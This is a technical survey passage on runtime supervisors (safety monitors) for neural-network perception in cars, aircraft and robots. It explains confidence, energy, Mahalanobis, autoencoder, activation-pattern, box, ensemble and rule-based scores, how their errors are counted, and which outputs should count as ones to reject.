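# Runtime supervisors for neural networks: how they are evaluated and used as safety mechanisms

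## What a runtime supervisor is and what evaluating one involves

A runtime supervisor is a component that runs beside a neural network in operation and accepts or rejects each of its outputs. The rest of the system acts on accepted outputs as usual and responds to a rejection with a fallback, such as braking, handing control to a person or switching to a simpler controller. Engineers fit supervisors mostly to networks that interpret camera images and other sensor signals in cars, aircraft and robots, where a wrong output can cause injury. Many authors call a supervisor a "runtime monitor" or "safety monitor", and some automotive researchers call it a "safety cage".

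Dependability engineers have long assumed that some faults will survive development, so they add simple devices to keep those faults from causing accidents. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) places supervisors for neural networks in this family. The older devices apply rules to quantities that a sensor measures directly. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mobile robot that compares its braking distance with a laser's reading of the distance to an obstacle. Engineers use neural networks for camera images because nobody can write such a rule for pixels, so a supervisor for such a network usually relies on statistical patterns in the training data.

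### Confident errors, and why testing leaves them in place

An image classifier usually ends in a step called softmax, which turns one raw score per class into positive numbers that add up to one. Engineers commonly treat the largest number as the network's confidence. Because the numbers cover only the classes used in training and must add up to one, they leave no probability for "none of these". Softmax also depends only on the differences between the raw scores, so if one class scores far above the rest, the confidence is close to 100%, whatever caused the gap.

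Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the gap between the leading class's score and the others can grow without limit in ReLU networks. These networks, a very common type, divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions and compute a linear function within each. When almost any input is multiplied by a larger and larger factor, it eventually stays in one region. From then on, every class score changes linearly with the factor, and the gap between the leading class and the others keeps widening. With two classes, softmax gives the leader a probability of 73% when the gap is 1 and 99.3% when it is 5.

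Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. To test how much of the effect remained, Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a classifier reached 99.9% confidence, then forced the pixel values back into the valid range. An ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as cars and cats, still had a confidence above 95% on 99.9% of these images.

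Purpose-built noise is a harsh test, but a classifier can also be too confident on ordinary photographs that belong to none of its classes. In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured a CIFAR-10 classifier with a test error of 5.79%. Its confidence averaged 97.98% on the CIFAR-10 test images and 84.22% on photographs of house numbers, which fit none of its ten classes. The simplest supervisors use this gap, but an average of 84.22% leaves room for many house numbers to receive as much confidence as a real car. Tang and colleagues also trained a classifier to be less confident on ambiguous synthetic images. Average confidence on house numbers fell to 13.18%, but on photographs from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with other classes, it fell only from 85.98% to 64.79%, and the error on CIFAR-10 rose to 7.52%.

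Testing before release does not remove the problem, partly because there are too many combinations of conditions to test. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, consider traffic scenes that vary in twenty conditions. If each condition has three values, there are 3<sup>20</sup>, or 3,486,784,401, combinations, and even one image of each would be a sparse sample. Testing on stored images can also make a system look safer than it is. Ferreira and colleagues cite work in which simulated driving exposed safety violations that tests on stored data had missed.

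Testing also has a limit that more test data would not remove. An error rate of 5.79% measures how often the classifier fails on familiar images, but not whether it is wrong about the image now in front of the camera. A supervisor assesses each output individually, though imperfectly. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) state in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* that supervisors complement rigorous testing and cannot replace it.

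### One image, from camera to brakes

SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a driving simulator, shows the parts at work. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published the whole design. An image takes the following path:

1. The radar picks up an object ahead, and the software computes the time to collision. If it is under four seconds, the latest camera image goes to the supervised network, a detector trained to find pedestrians.
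2. If the detector finds no pedestrian, the car does not brake. If it finds one, the image goes on to the supervisor.
3. The supervisor is an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Engineers trained it on the same kind of images as the detector, so it should rebuild familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The mean squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image is the anomaly score.
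4. If the score is above 0.004, the supervisor rejects the detection and the car does not brake. The object also stays rejected in every later frame.
5. If the score is 0.004 or lower, the supervisor accepts. A last check applies common-sense rules (pedestrians do not fly), and the car brakes at full power.

This supervisor examines an image only after the detector has reported a pedestrian. It can therefore prevent braking for a "ghost", such as a traffic cone mistaken for a person, but it cannot recover a pedestrian the detector missed. If it rejects a correct detection, the car fails to brake for a real person. Borg and colleagues accepted this because, in their hazard analysis, the driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses but has no chance to counteract sudden full braking. This reasoning holds as long as the driver is watching the road.

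Other designs put the supervisor elsewhere. It can observe the network's input, the values in its inner layers, its output, or several of these. In a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, Dario and colleagues placed two supervisors before the network and one after it, so some images never reach the network.

The fallback deserves as much attention as the supervisor, because a correct rejection does no good if the fallback is as hazardous as the error. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, want rejection to lead to a "safe track" built without machine learning, which engineers could certify by conventional methods. They point to a newspaper printing press in which a neural network controlled the ink feed and a traditional controller took over when the network's model of the process predicted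 badly. Few perception tasks have a conventional controller that can take over in this way. Ferreira and colleagues note that it is hard to design a simple controller that can drive a car without the network's interpretation of the scene. Handing over to a human is dangerous when there are only seconds to react, and an emergency stop may be dangerous on a motorway.

### Counting a supervisor's mistakes

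In general terms, a supervisor computes an anomaly score for each input or output, with higher scores meaning less trustworthy, and rejects whatever scores above a threshold. It can accept an output it should have rejected (a miss) or reject a good one (a false alarm). Lowering the threshold makes the supervisor stricter, so misses can't increase and false alarms can't decrease.

The usual measures are calculated from a table of four counts. Here "positive" means "should be rejected", whereas for SMIRK's detector a positive is a pedestrian. The numbers are invented for illustration.

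| | Supervisor rejects | Supervisor accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should be rejected (positive) | 80 | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| Good (negative) | 45 (false alarms) | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of bad outputs that the supervisor rejects, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of rejected outputs that were bad, here 80 of 125, or 64%. The false positive rate is the share of good outputs that the supervisor rejects, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is a poor guide. It is 93.5% here, but a supervisor that accepted everything would reach 90% without catching any bad outputs.

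Precision also depends on how common bad outputs are. Suppose the same supervisor, with the same recall and false positive rate, checks 10,000 outputs of which only 100 are bad. It still catches 80 of them but raises 495 false alarms, so precision drops to 14%. Test sets often contain a far higher proportion of bad cases than normal operation does, so precision may be lower on the road than in the laboratory.

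Studies generally use "positive" to mean an input that the supervisor should flag. Ferreira and colleagues count a rejected invalid input as a true positive, and *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), a study of monitors for driving models, treats "unsafe" as the positive class and an alarm as the positive prediction. Studies differ on which inputs belong in the positive class. Henriksson and colleagues define positives as outliers, inputs chosen to be unlike the training data, even though a network may handle some of them correctly.

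### Measuring the data and measuring the supervisor

In 2018 Cheng and colleagues proposed quantitative projection coverage, a measure of how well a set of test data covers combinations of conditions. Nobody can collect every combination, so the measure requires only every combination of a small number of conditions, such as every pair, with more examples of the cases that matter more. Even in SMIRK's deliberately narrow world, six properties of a scene, such as the pedestrian's speed and distance, give 2,430 combinations. Borg and colleagues reduced these to 25 test scenarios that still include every pair of values.

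A year later, Henriksson and colleagues observed that researchers chose their own scenarios and metrics to test each supervisor and had no established framework for comparing the results. They proposed a framework with seven metrics and six test cases built from four data sets.

The 2018 proposal measures data, whereas the 2019 proposal measures supervisors. Projection coverage can be computed from labelled images without a network or supervisor, so a perfect value doesn't show whether a supervisor rejects the right outputs. Conversely, a supervisor can get perfect results on test data that leaves out some conditions. In one of the 2019 experiments, an autoencoder trained on simulated images of a sunny motorway gave every foggy image and every city image a higher anomaly score than any sunny motorway image in the test set. This result doesn't show how the supervisor would handle fog in a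 city at night, because the test data contained no such case. An evaluation therefore needs both measures. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026), a recent paper on driving, likewise ties reliable deployment to knowing where a model's confidence is unwarranted and where the data are sparse.

The two lines of work use "coverage" in different senses. In the 2019 framework, it means the share of inputs whose outputs the supervisor accepts, called acceptance coverage below. In the table above, this is 875 of 1,000, or 87.5%. It is paired with risk, the error rate among accepted outputs, which is 20 of 875, or 2.3%, compared with 10% without a supervisor. Projection coverage measures how fully a data set fills the combinations of conditions. Changing the supervisor's threshold affects acceptance coverage but not projection coverage. High projection coverage is always desirable in a test set, but high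 acceptance coverage is desirable only if the risk stays low.

### What an evaluation has to settle

Filling in a table of counts requires a definition of a bad output, and the obvious definition can mislead. Borg and colleagues scored a detection as wrong if the detector's box overlapped too little with the true outline of the pedestrian. In one case they show, the overlap was 30%, so the detection counted as false, but braking would have been right. A supervisor that rejected this detection would be scored as correct even though it would have stopped the car from braking for a person.

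An evaluator must also choose which inputs to take the counts on. Data made for a task may not match the conditions in which the system will be used. Dario and colleagues found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images in a public runway data set lay within the range of aircraft positions and angles specified for their landing system.

SMIRK's threshold of 0.004 is roughly the value at which the number of rejected images equals the number of outliers in the validation data. If the engineers had put twice as many outliers into that data, the same rule would have produced a stricter supervisor, even though the danger on the road would have been the same.

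The last thing to evaluate is the supervisor's effect on the whole system, which a table of counts doesn't show. Ferreira and colleagues describe one way to measure it, which is to run the same simulated scenarios with and without the supervisor and count both the accidents it prevents and its unnecessary interventions. An alarm must also arrive before the car acts, so *Drive the Thoughts* compares each monitor's delay with the pace of a driving model that makes ten plans a second. For the same reason, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers set a required response and a deadline for every condition they monitor. It also recommends specifying what happens when the monitor itself fails, whether from stale data, a wrong threshold or a lost connection.

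## How supervisors score an output

A supervisor can compute its anomaly score from values at several points in the supervised network. An image classifier passes an image through a series of layers made of units called neurons, and each neuron outputs one number. The numbers from the last layer before the output layer are the network's features, a compressed description of the image. The output layer uses these features to compute the raw scores for softmax. The point a supervisor reads from determines what it can detect, what access its builder needs and how much computation it adds.

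### Confidence in the output

The simplest anomaly score is 1 minus the largest softmax probability. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed this score, although it noted that the probability itself is misleading. The paper's classifier for handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. But a supervisor only needs to rank outputs, so a threshold can separate some of the wrong ones if they tend to have lower confidence than the right ones, even when the probabilities are inaccurate.

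*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) introduced the energy score, which also uses the overall level of the raw scores. Softmax discards this level. Energy is the negative logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the raw scores, and a higher energy is more suspicious. The table compares the two scores for two images, using invented outputs from a network with three classes (car, cyclist and pedestrian).

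| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 6, 3, 2 | 2, −1, −2 |
| Sum of exponentials | 403.4 + 20.1 + 7.4 = 430.9 | 7.389 + 0.368 + 0.135 = 7.892 |
| Largest softmax probability | 403.4 / 430.9 = 93.6% | 7.389 / 7.892 = 93.6% |
| 1 minus the largest probability | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Energy | −log 430.9 = −6.07 | −log 7.892 = −2.07 |

Two images can have nearly the same confidence score but different energies. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

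Training lowers the energy of training images because it raises the raw score of the correct class, which usually dominates the sum. Nothing in ordinary training raises the energy of unfamiliar images. The theorem of Hein and colleagues is therefore a problem for energy too. If scaling up an input raises the leading raw score along with the gap, the energy falls without limit and the supervisor accepts the input. On ordinary photographs the failure is partial. With thresholds that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, energy accepted 33% of unfamiliar images and softmax confidence accepted 51%.

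Another remedy is to divide the raw scores by a constant, the "temperature", before applying softmax. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) showed 10,000 pictures of clothing to a digit classifier, which classified about 4,000 of them as digits with at least 95% confidence. With a temperature of 3 and a cutoff of 60%, they could filter out much of the clothing and still accept the digits. Temperature would not help with images A and B, because the differences between raw scores would still be the same for both images after division.

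All these scores measure how strongly the network's output favors one class, not how familiar the image is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows that networks can be uncertain about familiar images and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many pictures in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, contain several objects and so have more than one correct label. Networks trained on ImageNet were less certain about these pictures, although they came from the same collection as the training images. Fourteen networks were also often certain about unfamiliar images. Thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. Uncertainty about pictures with several correct labels is less of a problem for a supervisor than for a pure novelty detector, because a network is also more likely to choose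 the wrong label when its output is split between two.

### Distance from the training features

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) moved the measurement back one step, to the features, in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. Their method models the features of each class as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud around a centre:

1. Run the training images through the finished network and average the features of each class c. The average, μ<sub>c</sub>, is the centre of that class's cloud.
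2. Compute one covariance matrix Σ for all classes. It records how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together.
3. In operation, take the features f of the new image and compute (f − μ<sub>c</sub>)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (f − μ<sub>c</sub>) for every class. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, and the smallest value is the anomaly score.

The covariance matrix matters because an image can have an unusual combination of features even when each value is ordinary. Suppose a class has two features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both two standard deviations from the mean on each feature, so a check of each feature alone would accept both, but the squared Mahalanobis distance is 4.2 for the first and 80 for the second.

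Lee and colleagues added two optional steps. The first changes the image slightly to reduce the distance, which tends to fall more for familiar images. The second measures the distance at several layers and combines the results. In one experiment with a CIFAR-10 classifier, the two steps together raised the share of house-number images rejected from 54.5% to 96.4%, with 95% of CIFAR-10 images still accepted. They also require more computation, because changing the image takes a backward pass through the network, as is normally done in training, and then a second forward pass.

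A distance-based score can only reflect differences that the network has learned to represent. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether Mahalanobis distance could pick out dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so the features of the two animals overlapped. A randomly chosen dog had a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen image from the three training classes only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

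Even when the features contain the difference between outliers and normal inputs, many irrelevant features can obscure it. Li and colleagues found that keeping only the most informative directions in feature space improved detection considerably, but they needed examples of the outliers to find those directions. The directions that best revealed one kind of outlier made the supervisor worse at detecting others.

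### Rebuilding the image

An autoencoder needs no access to the supervised network. SMIRK's supervisor uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error as its anomaly score. A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds a probability model. Its first half turns the image into a mean and a spread for each number in a short code. The model draws a random code from the distribution these define, and its second half rebuilds the image from that code. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises codes that stray from a fixed standard distribution. The reconstruction term minus the penalty is a lower bound on the logarithm of the image's likelihood under the model. A supervisor can use either the reconstruction error or the negative of this bound as its score.

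*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) applied reconstruction error to self-driving cars in a supervisor called SelfOracle. Warning signs appeared in images as early as 60 frames, or about six seconds, before the car misbehaved. The researchers warn that their test tracks may have made early detection easier, because the artificial disturbances grew smoothly. An abrupt change would give less warning. *MarMot* (2023), a study of driving supervisors, used four of SelfOracle's autoencoders, ranging from a network with one hidden layer to a VAE, all trained on the same images as the driving network.

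Because the autoencoder is independent of the supervised network, it has no information about which images the network handles well. It may reject an unusual image that the network processes correctly, or accept a familiar-looking one that the network gets wrong.

Another difficulty is that an image's likelihood under the training distribution can't alone settle whether the image came from somewhere else, because that also depends on what unfamiliar images look like, which nobody knows in advance. Li and colleagues illustrate this with single numbers in place of images. In their example, familiar numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar numbers gives −2 and 2 the same likelihood, although −2 is almost certainly familiar and 2 probably is not. A bad model centred far to the left would rank the numbers correctly,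 because its likelihood falls steadily from left to right.

### On/off patterns of neurons

Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero when their weighted input is zero or negative. Each neuron is either off (0) or on (above 0), so a layer's on/off pattern can be written as a string of bits, with one bit per neuron. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, record the strings that occur in training and treat any other string as a warning.

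Take a layer of four neurons and the class "stop sign". Three training images that the network classified correctly give these values:

| Training image | Neuron values | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1, 0, 0.7, 0 | 1010 |
| 2 | 1.4, 0, 1.9, 0 | 1010 |
| 3 | 0.8, 0.3, 1.1, 0 | 1110 |

The supervisor stores the set {1010, 1110} for stop signs and a separate set for every other class. It keeps each set as a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes/no checks that merges branches with the same outcome. The stop-sign diagram checks whether neurons 1 and 3 are on and neuron 4 is off, and skips neuron 2 because it can be either. In operation, the supervisor looks up the pattern in the set for the class the network predicted. A lookup takes at most one check per neuron, however many training images went into the set.

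A supervisor that accepted only the patterns seen in training would reject too much, so Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka also accept patterns within a chosen Hamming distance of those, meaning the number of bits in which two patterns differ. Allowing a distance of 1 adds six patterns, including 1011 and 0010, so the supervisor accepts 8 of the 16 possible patterns. It rejects an image labelled "stop sign" with the pattern 0101, which is at distance 3 from the nearest pattern seen in training. Allowing a distance of 2 would make the supervisor accept 14 patterns, and a distance of 3 would make it accept all 16.

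Their experiment with handwritten digits shows the same trade-off, with enlargement making each rejection more likely to be correct but letting more errors through. The network misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. With no enlargement, the supervisor rejected 7.66% of all images, and 10.70% of those rejections were errors. At distance 2, it rejected 0.6%, and 31.66% of those were errors. Multiplying each pair of figures and dividing by the 1.19% error rate gives the share of errors caught, which fell from about 69% to about 16%.

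Decision diagrams become unwieldy beyond about 200 variables, so large layers require selecting a subset of neurons. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka keep the neurons with the most influence on the class score. For the layer just before the output, this influence is usually the weight that connects the neuron to the class. A later team avoided diagrams by storing the patterns as arrays on a graphics processor and comparing them in parallel.

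### Boxes around neuron values

An on/off pattern treats neuron values of 0.01 and 100 as the same. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) instead records the lowest and highest value of each neuron for correctly classified training images. These ranges form a box in the space of neuron values, and the supervisor rejects an output if its neuron values lie outside all the boxes for the predicted class. The check takes two comparisons per neuron for each box.

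One box per class can enclose a lot of empty space, so Henzinger and colleagues first sort the values into clusters and draw a box around each. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem's *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) gives an example with two neurons. The correctly classified inputs form one cluster with values between about 0.06 and 0.22 and another with values between 0.61 and 0.79. Two misclassified inputs have values between 0.28 and 0.39. A single box around all the correct inputs would also contain both errors, but two separate boxes exclude them. Wu and colleagues also draw a box around the misclassified inputs, so that a supervisor can recognise inputs that resemble past mistakes.

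If a position is outside every box, no training image used to build the boxes produced those values. A position inside a box shows much less, because part of the box may never have contained a training image. Engineers can make it more informative by combining the supervisor with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan explain that a verifier can try to prove that no values inside the box lead the remaining layers to a specified unsafe output. This proof is much easier because it covers only part of the network. It assumes that the values stay inside the box, which the supervisor checks during operation.

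Boxes are sensitive to odd training images, because a single extreme value can stretch a box. *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) replaces the full range with an interval that holds about 95% of each neuron's values within a cluster. With 100 neurons, an ordinary image would then have about five values outside their intervals, so the supervisor raises an alarm only if too few values are inside. In the paper's two-neuron example, a supervisor with a single interval per neuron accepts the values (2, 4), but the clustered version rejects them because no cluster combines a low first value with a high second one.

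On CIFAR-10, with thresholds set to accept 90% of correctly classified images, clustering raised the share of misclassified images caught from 5.2% to 21.7%. Monitoring only the most influential quarter of the neurons reduced computation and still caught 19.6%, but even the full version missed nearly four in five misclassified images. Clustering made Mahalanobis distance perform worse, perhaps because the covariance matrix already describes how neurons vary together and splitting the data into clusters leaves less data to estimate each matrix.

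Small changes in the scene cause another kind of false alarm. When Cheng tried activation monitors on a laboratory race track, slight shifts in lighting produced patterns that had not appeared with the training images. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) accounts for such changes when the supervisor is built. For each training image, an algorithm calculates the lowest and highest values that each monitored neuron could take if every pixel changed by up to a chosen amount Δ. Box supervisors widen their boxes to include these bounds. Pattern supervisors mark a neuron's bit as "don't care" if its bounds lie on both sides of the threshold between off and on.

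In the stop-sign example, suppose that small changes to image 1 could move neuron 2 anywhere between 0 and 0.2 but could not switch any other neuron. The supervisor would then store the pattern 1–10, which covers both 1010 and 1110. Hamming enlargement would also admit patterns such as 0010, which none of these small changes can produce.

The method guarantees that the supervisor never raises an alarm for an image within Δ of a training image. If the supervisor stores classes separately, this holds only when the network predicts the same class for both images. On the race track, false alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125% of images, or from one every 16 seconds to one every 80 seconds on average at ten images a second. The supervisor detected darkness, a construction site and ice about as often as before. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the supervisor will catch any particular error, and a larger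 Δ makes it accept more images.

### Disagreement between networks

Several networks trained for the same task should agree on inputs that their training data covers well and may differ on others. The ensemble in *MarMot* has ten driving networks with the same design but different starting weights and splits of the training data. The system uses their average output, with the standard deviation as the anomaly score. This works for outputs without a softmax probability, such as a steering angle. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network. It runs the same image several times, switching off a random selection of neurons each time, and measures how much the outputs vary.

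For classifiers, disagreement between networks can separate two kinds of doubt that look the same in an average. Two networks might each give "car" and "truck" a probability of 50%, or one might be certain of "car" and the other certain of "truck". The average is 50% for each class in both cases, but the networks disagree only in the second. The usual measure of disagreement is the entropy of the average prediction, which is highest when all classes are equally likely, minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is 0 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, which is the largest possible value for two networks.

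Networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer. Li and colleagues argue that this problem gets worse with more training data, because fewer weight settings remain plausible, so the networks differ less. They tested this with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks that represented uncertainty about the weights of its last layer. As they added training images, this uncertainty shrank and the classifier got worse at detecting unfamiliar images, until its performance was close to that of an ordinary single network. The added images were of the same kind, so they provided no information about other objects.

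### Rules and consistency over time

Some supervisors check whether an output makes sense, without measuring how the network produced it. Examples include SMIRK's common-sense rules and a rule that a car cannot jump across the road between two frames. If a detector draws a bounding box (a rectangle around a detected object) for a pedestrian in the middle of an empty lane, a consistency check would flag the box because the previous frames showed nobody there or nearby. It can also flag an object that vanishes or a label that flips from "car" to "pedestrian" and back.

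Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe one system that derives its rules from training data. It divides the image into regions and lists the positions and sizes of the labelled objects that occurred in each. It raises an alarm when a detection's position or size is not on the list. Other systems let engineers write rules in a formal language for statements about time and space, although one such tool, PerceMon, slows down sharply as the number of objects in a frame grows. Schotschneider and colleagues describe a supervisor that checks whether the edges in a camera image match the edges in the outputs of two different tasks, a depth map and a map of object types, both computed from that image.

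These checks are easy to explain to a safety assessor, but they miss consistent errors. For example, a detector that overlooks a pedestrian in every frame does not break any continuity rule. The checks can also flag correct detections, such as a child who runs out from behind a parked van. Waiting for more frames helps to distinguish a real child from a false detection, but at ten frames a second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second moves two metres per frame.

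### Checking for the features the network needs

Most of the scores above measure whether something is unusual. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes, for aircraft, checking for the evidence that a correct output requires. Its network finds four key points of a runway in a camera image. The network divides the image into 256 patches and describes each with a vector of 384 numbers. Because the individual numbers are hard to interpret, an algorithm learns 512 directions, called atoms, such that a sum of at most eight of them approximates each vector.

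The researchers then sort the atoms into "content" and "style" using images from a flight simulator and three satellite or mapping services, which show runways in different visual styles. Atoms that are about equally active in all four sources count as content, and the rest count as style. Typical content atoms respond to runway markings and tarmac edges, while typical style atoms respond to colours and rendering quirks. Content atoms account for 82% of the network's reliance on the atoms, measured by combining each atom's typical strength with its weight in the final calculation.

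The supervisor checks which atoms are active in the parts of the image that determined the output. It rejects the output by default, and each selected atom that is active can only raise its trust. It needed 34 of the 512 atoms, and 78% of them were content atoms. Valentin and colleagues randomly paired crops that had a runway with crops that contained none of its corners. The supervisor gave the crop with a runway the higher trust in 96% of the pairs.

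The experiment tested only whether the method could detect a missing runway, which is easier than detecting that the network has misplaced a corner of a visible one. The method might also miss a truck on the runway, because all the required atoms could still be active. The sorting of atoms also depends on the four sources. If all of them show clear skies, an atom that responds to clear sky counts as content. Relying on content doesn't guarantee accuracy either. A second network, which was not pretrained on other images as the first was, relied on content almost as much (80%), but its median error was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first. After a rejection, an engineer can inspect which expected features were absent, which is an advantage over methods that give only a single distance or energy.

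### Access and running cost

A manufacturer that buys a detector from a supplier may receive only its final outputs, in which case it cannot use several families of supervisors. The table lists what each family requires.

| Family | What it reads in operation | Preparation | Added work per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, energy | Class probabilities; raw scores for energy | None beyond a threshold | A few operations per class |
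| Mahalanobis distance | Features | Class means and covariance from labelled training data | One distance per class; extra passes for the nudged version |
| Autoencoder | The image | A second network, trained on similar images | One run of the second network |
| Activation patterns | On/off state of one layer | Stored patterns from labelled training data | At most one question per neuron |
| Boxes and intervals | Neuron values in one layer | Clusters and ranges from labelled training data | Two comparisons per neuron and box |
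| Ensemble | Outputs of all members | Training of every member | One run of each extra member |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Repeated outputs of one network | A network that allows dropout in operation | One run per sample |
| Rules and consistency | Outputs, often over several frames; sometimes other sensors | Written rules or labelled data | Usually small, but grows with the number of objects |
| Required features | Patch vectors and their weights in the output | A learned set of atoms and a small classifier | A search for active atoms and a weighted sum |

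Schotschneider and colleagues write that supervisors of inner layers often need substantial computing resources. Some do, but Henzinger and colleagues report no significant overhead for boxes, which reuse values the network has already computed. Ensembles need the most computing. Ten networks take about ten times as long to run as one, or ten times the hardware if they run in parallel.

A supervisor can combine several scores that take little compute, but scores from the same network can fail on the same inputs. Li and colleagues added Mahalanobis distance to softmax confidence and found that the sum helped with some networks and some kinds of outlier, but not consistently. The network computes its raw scores from its features, so if it gives a dog and a cat the same features, they also get the same raw scores, softmax probabilities and energy. An autoencoder or a radar gets its information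 from outside the network, so it can still detect a difference that the features have lost.

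## What counts as an output that should be rejected

Researchers have used at least four criteria to decide which outputs a supervisor should reject. These criteria can conflict on the same image, so a supervisor can score very well under one and poorly under another.

### Four targets

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which engineers intend a system to work. The term comes from the car industry, and the European aviation regulator, EASA, has adapted it to components built with machine learning. In the landing system of Dario and colleagues, for example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and within set angles of approach, in clear daylight without fog or rain, with the whole runway in view. If the target is "outside the ODD", the supervisor should reject every input recorded outside these conditions. It can check some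 of the conditions without the image, for instance by reading the aircraft's position from satellite navigation.

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not come from the distribution that produced the training data. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) points out that whether an input is OOD does not depend on the task the network performs. Nobody can write down the distribution behind a collection of photographs, so experimenters treat the test images published with the training set as in-distribution and choose other images to count as OOD. These may be images of classes absent from the training data (novelty), altered images of classes in the training data, such as blurred ones (covariate shift), or images that an attacker has manipulated to cause errors (adversarial attacks).

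The third target depends on the network. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

D<sub>f</sub> = {x | f(x) = Ω(x)}

An input x is out-of-model-scope (OMS) if the network's output f(x) differs from the correct answer Ω(x). A perfect supervisor for f rejects exactly these inputs. Retraining the network changes which images it gets wrong, and so which ones the supervisor should reject, although the operational design domain (ODD) and the choice of out-of-distribution (OOD) images can stay the same.

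An output is hazardous if acting on it could cause harm in the current situation. Whether it could depends on the network, the rest of the system and the circumstances at the time. Ferreira and colleagues describe a study of a self-driving car in which the obstacle detector's errors threatened safety only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, likewise urge roboticists to consider how well the whole robot performs in out-of-distribution conditions.

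### Four hard cases

The table applies the first three targets to four images. It assumes an ODD that requires daylight, reasonably sharp images and only objects that the network has a class for.

| Image | Outside the ODD? | Out-of-distribution? | Out-of-model-scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A truck in near darkness, still classified as a truck | Yes | Yes, if the training images were all bright | No |
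| A clear photograph of a frog, misclassified by a network trained on frogs | No | No | Yes |
| A frog shown to a cat-or-dog classifier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A dog blurred past recognition, classified as a dog | Yes | Yes | Disputable |

The dark truck example shows that an unfamiliar input does not always produce a wrong output. In a similar example from Guérin and colleagues, a classifier still recognised a cat after they had brightened the photograph by a factor of four. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier's answer stayed the same, but two recent OOD detectors ranked the image as much less familiar than before.

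The misclassified frog is the opposite case, and it is more dangerous for a supervisor that only detects unfamiliar inputs, because nothing about the image is unfamiliar. When the cat-or-dog classifier is given a frog, the targets coincide, because neither answer can be right.

The blurred image of a dog is a problem for the definition of model scope. The original photograph is labeled "dog", so the network is correct by that label. But if no person could tell what the blurred image shows, it is unclear whether Ω(x) should still be "dog" or whether the image no longer has a correct answer.

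The table has no column for hazard because an image and its label are not enough to determine whether an error is hazardous. Ferreira and colleagues consider an emergency braking system that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for a moving vehicle. Mistaking a pedestrian for a vehicle could be fatal at short range, but at 200 metres the system has time to correct the mistake using later frames.

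### The argument for scoring supervisors on errors

Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate supervisors by the errors they catch, whether or not the inputs are OOD. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A supervisor exists to stop a network's errors before they spread through the system. OOD detection is a stand-in for this task, based on the belief that a network knows what its training data contain.
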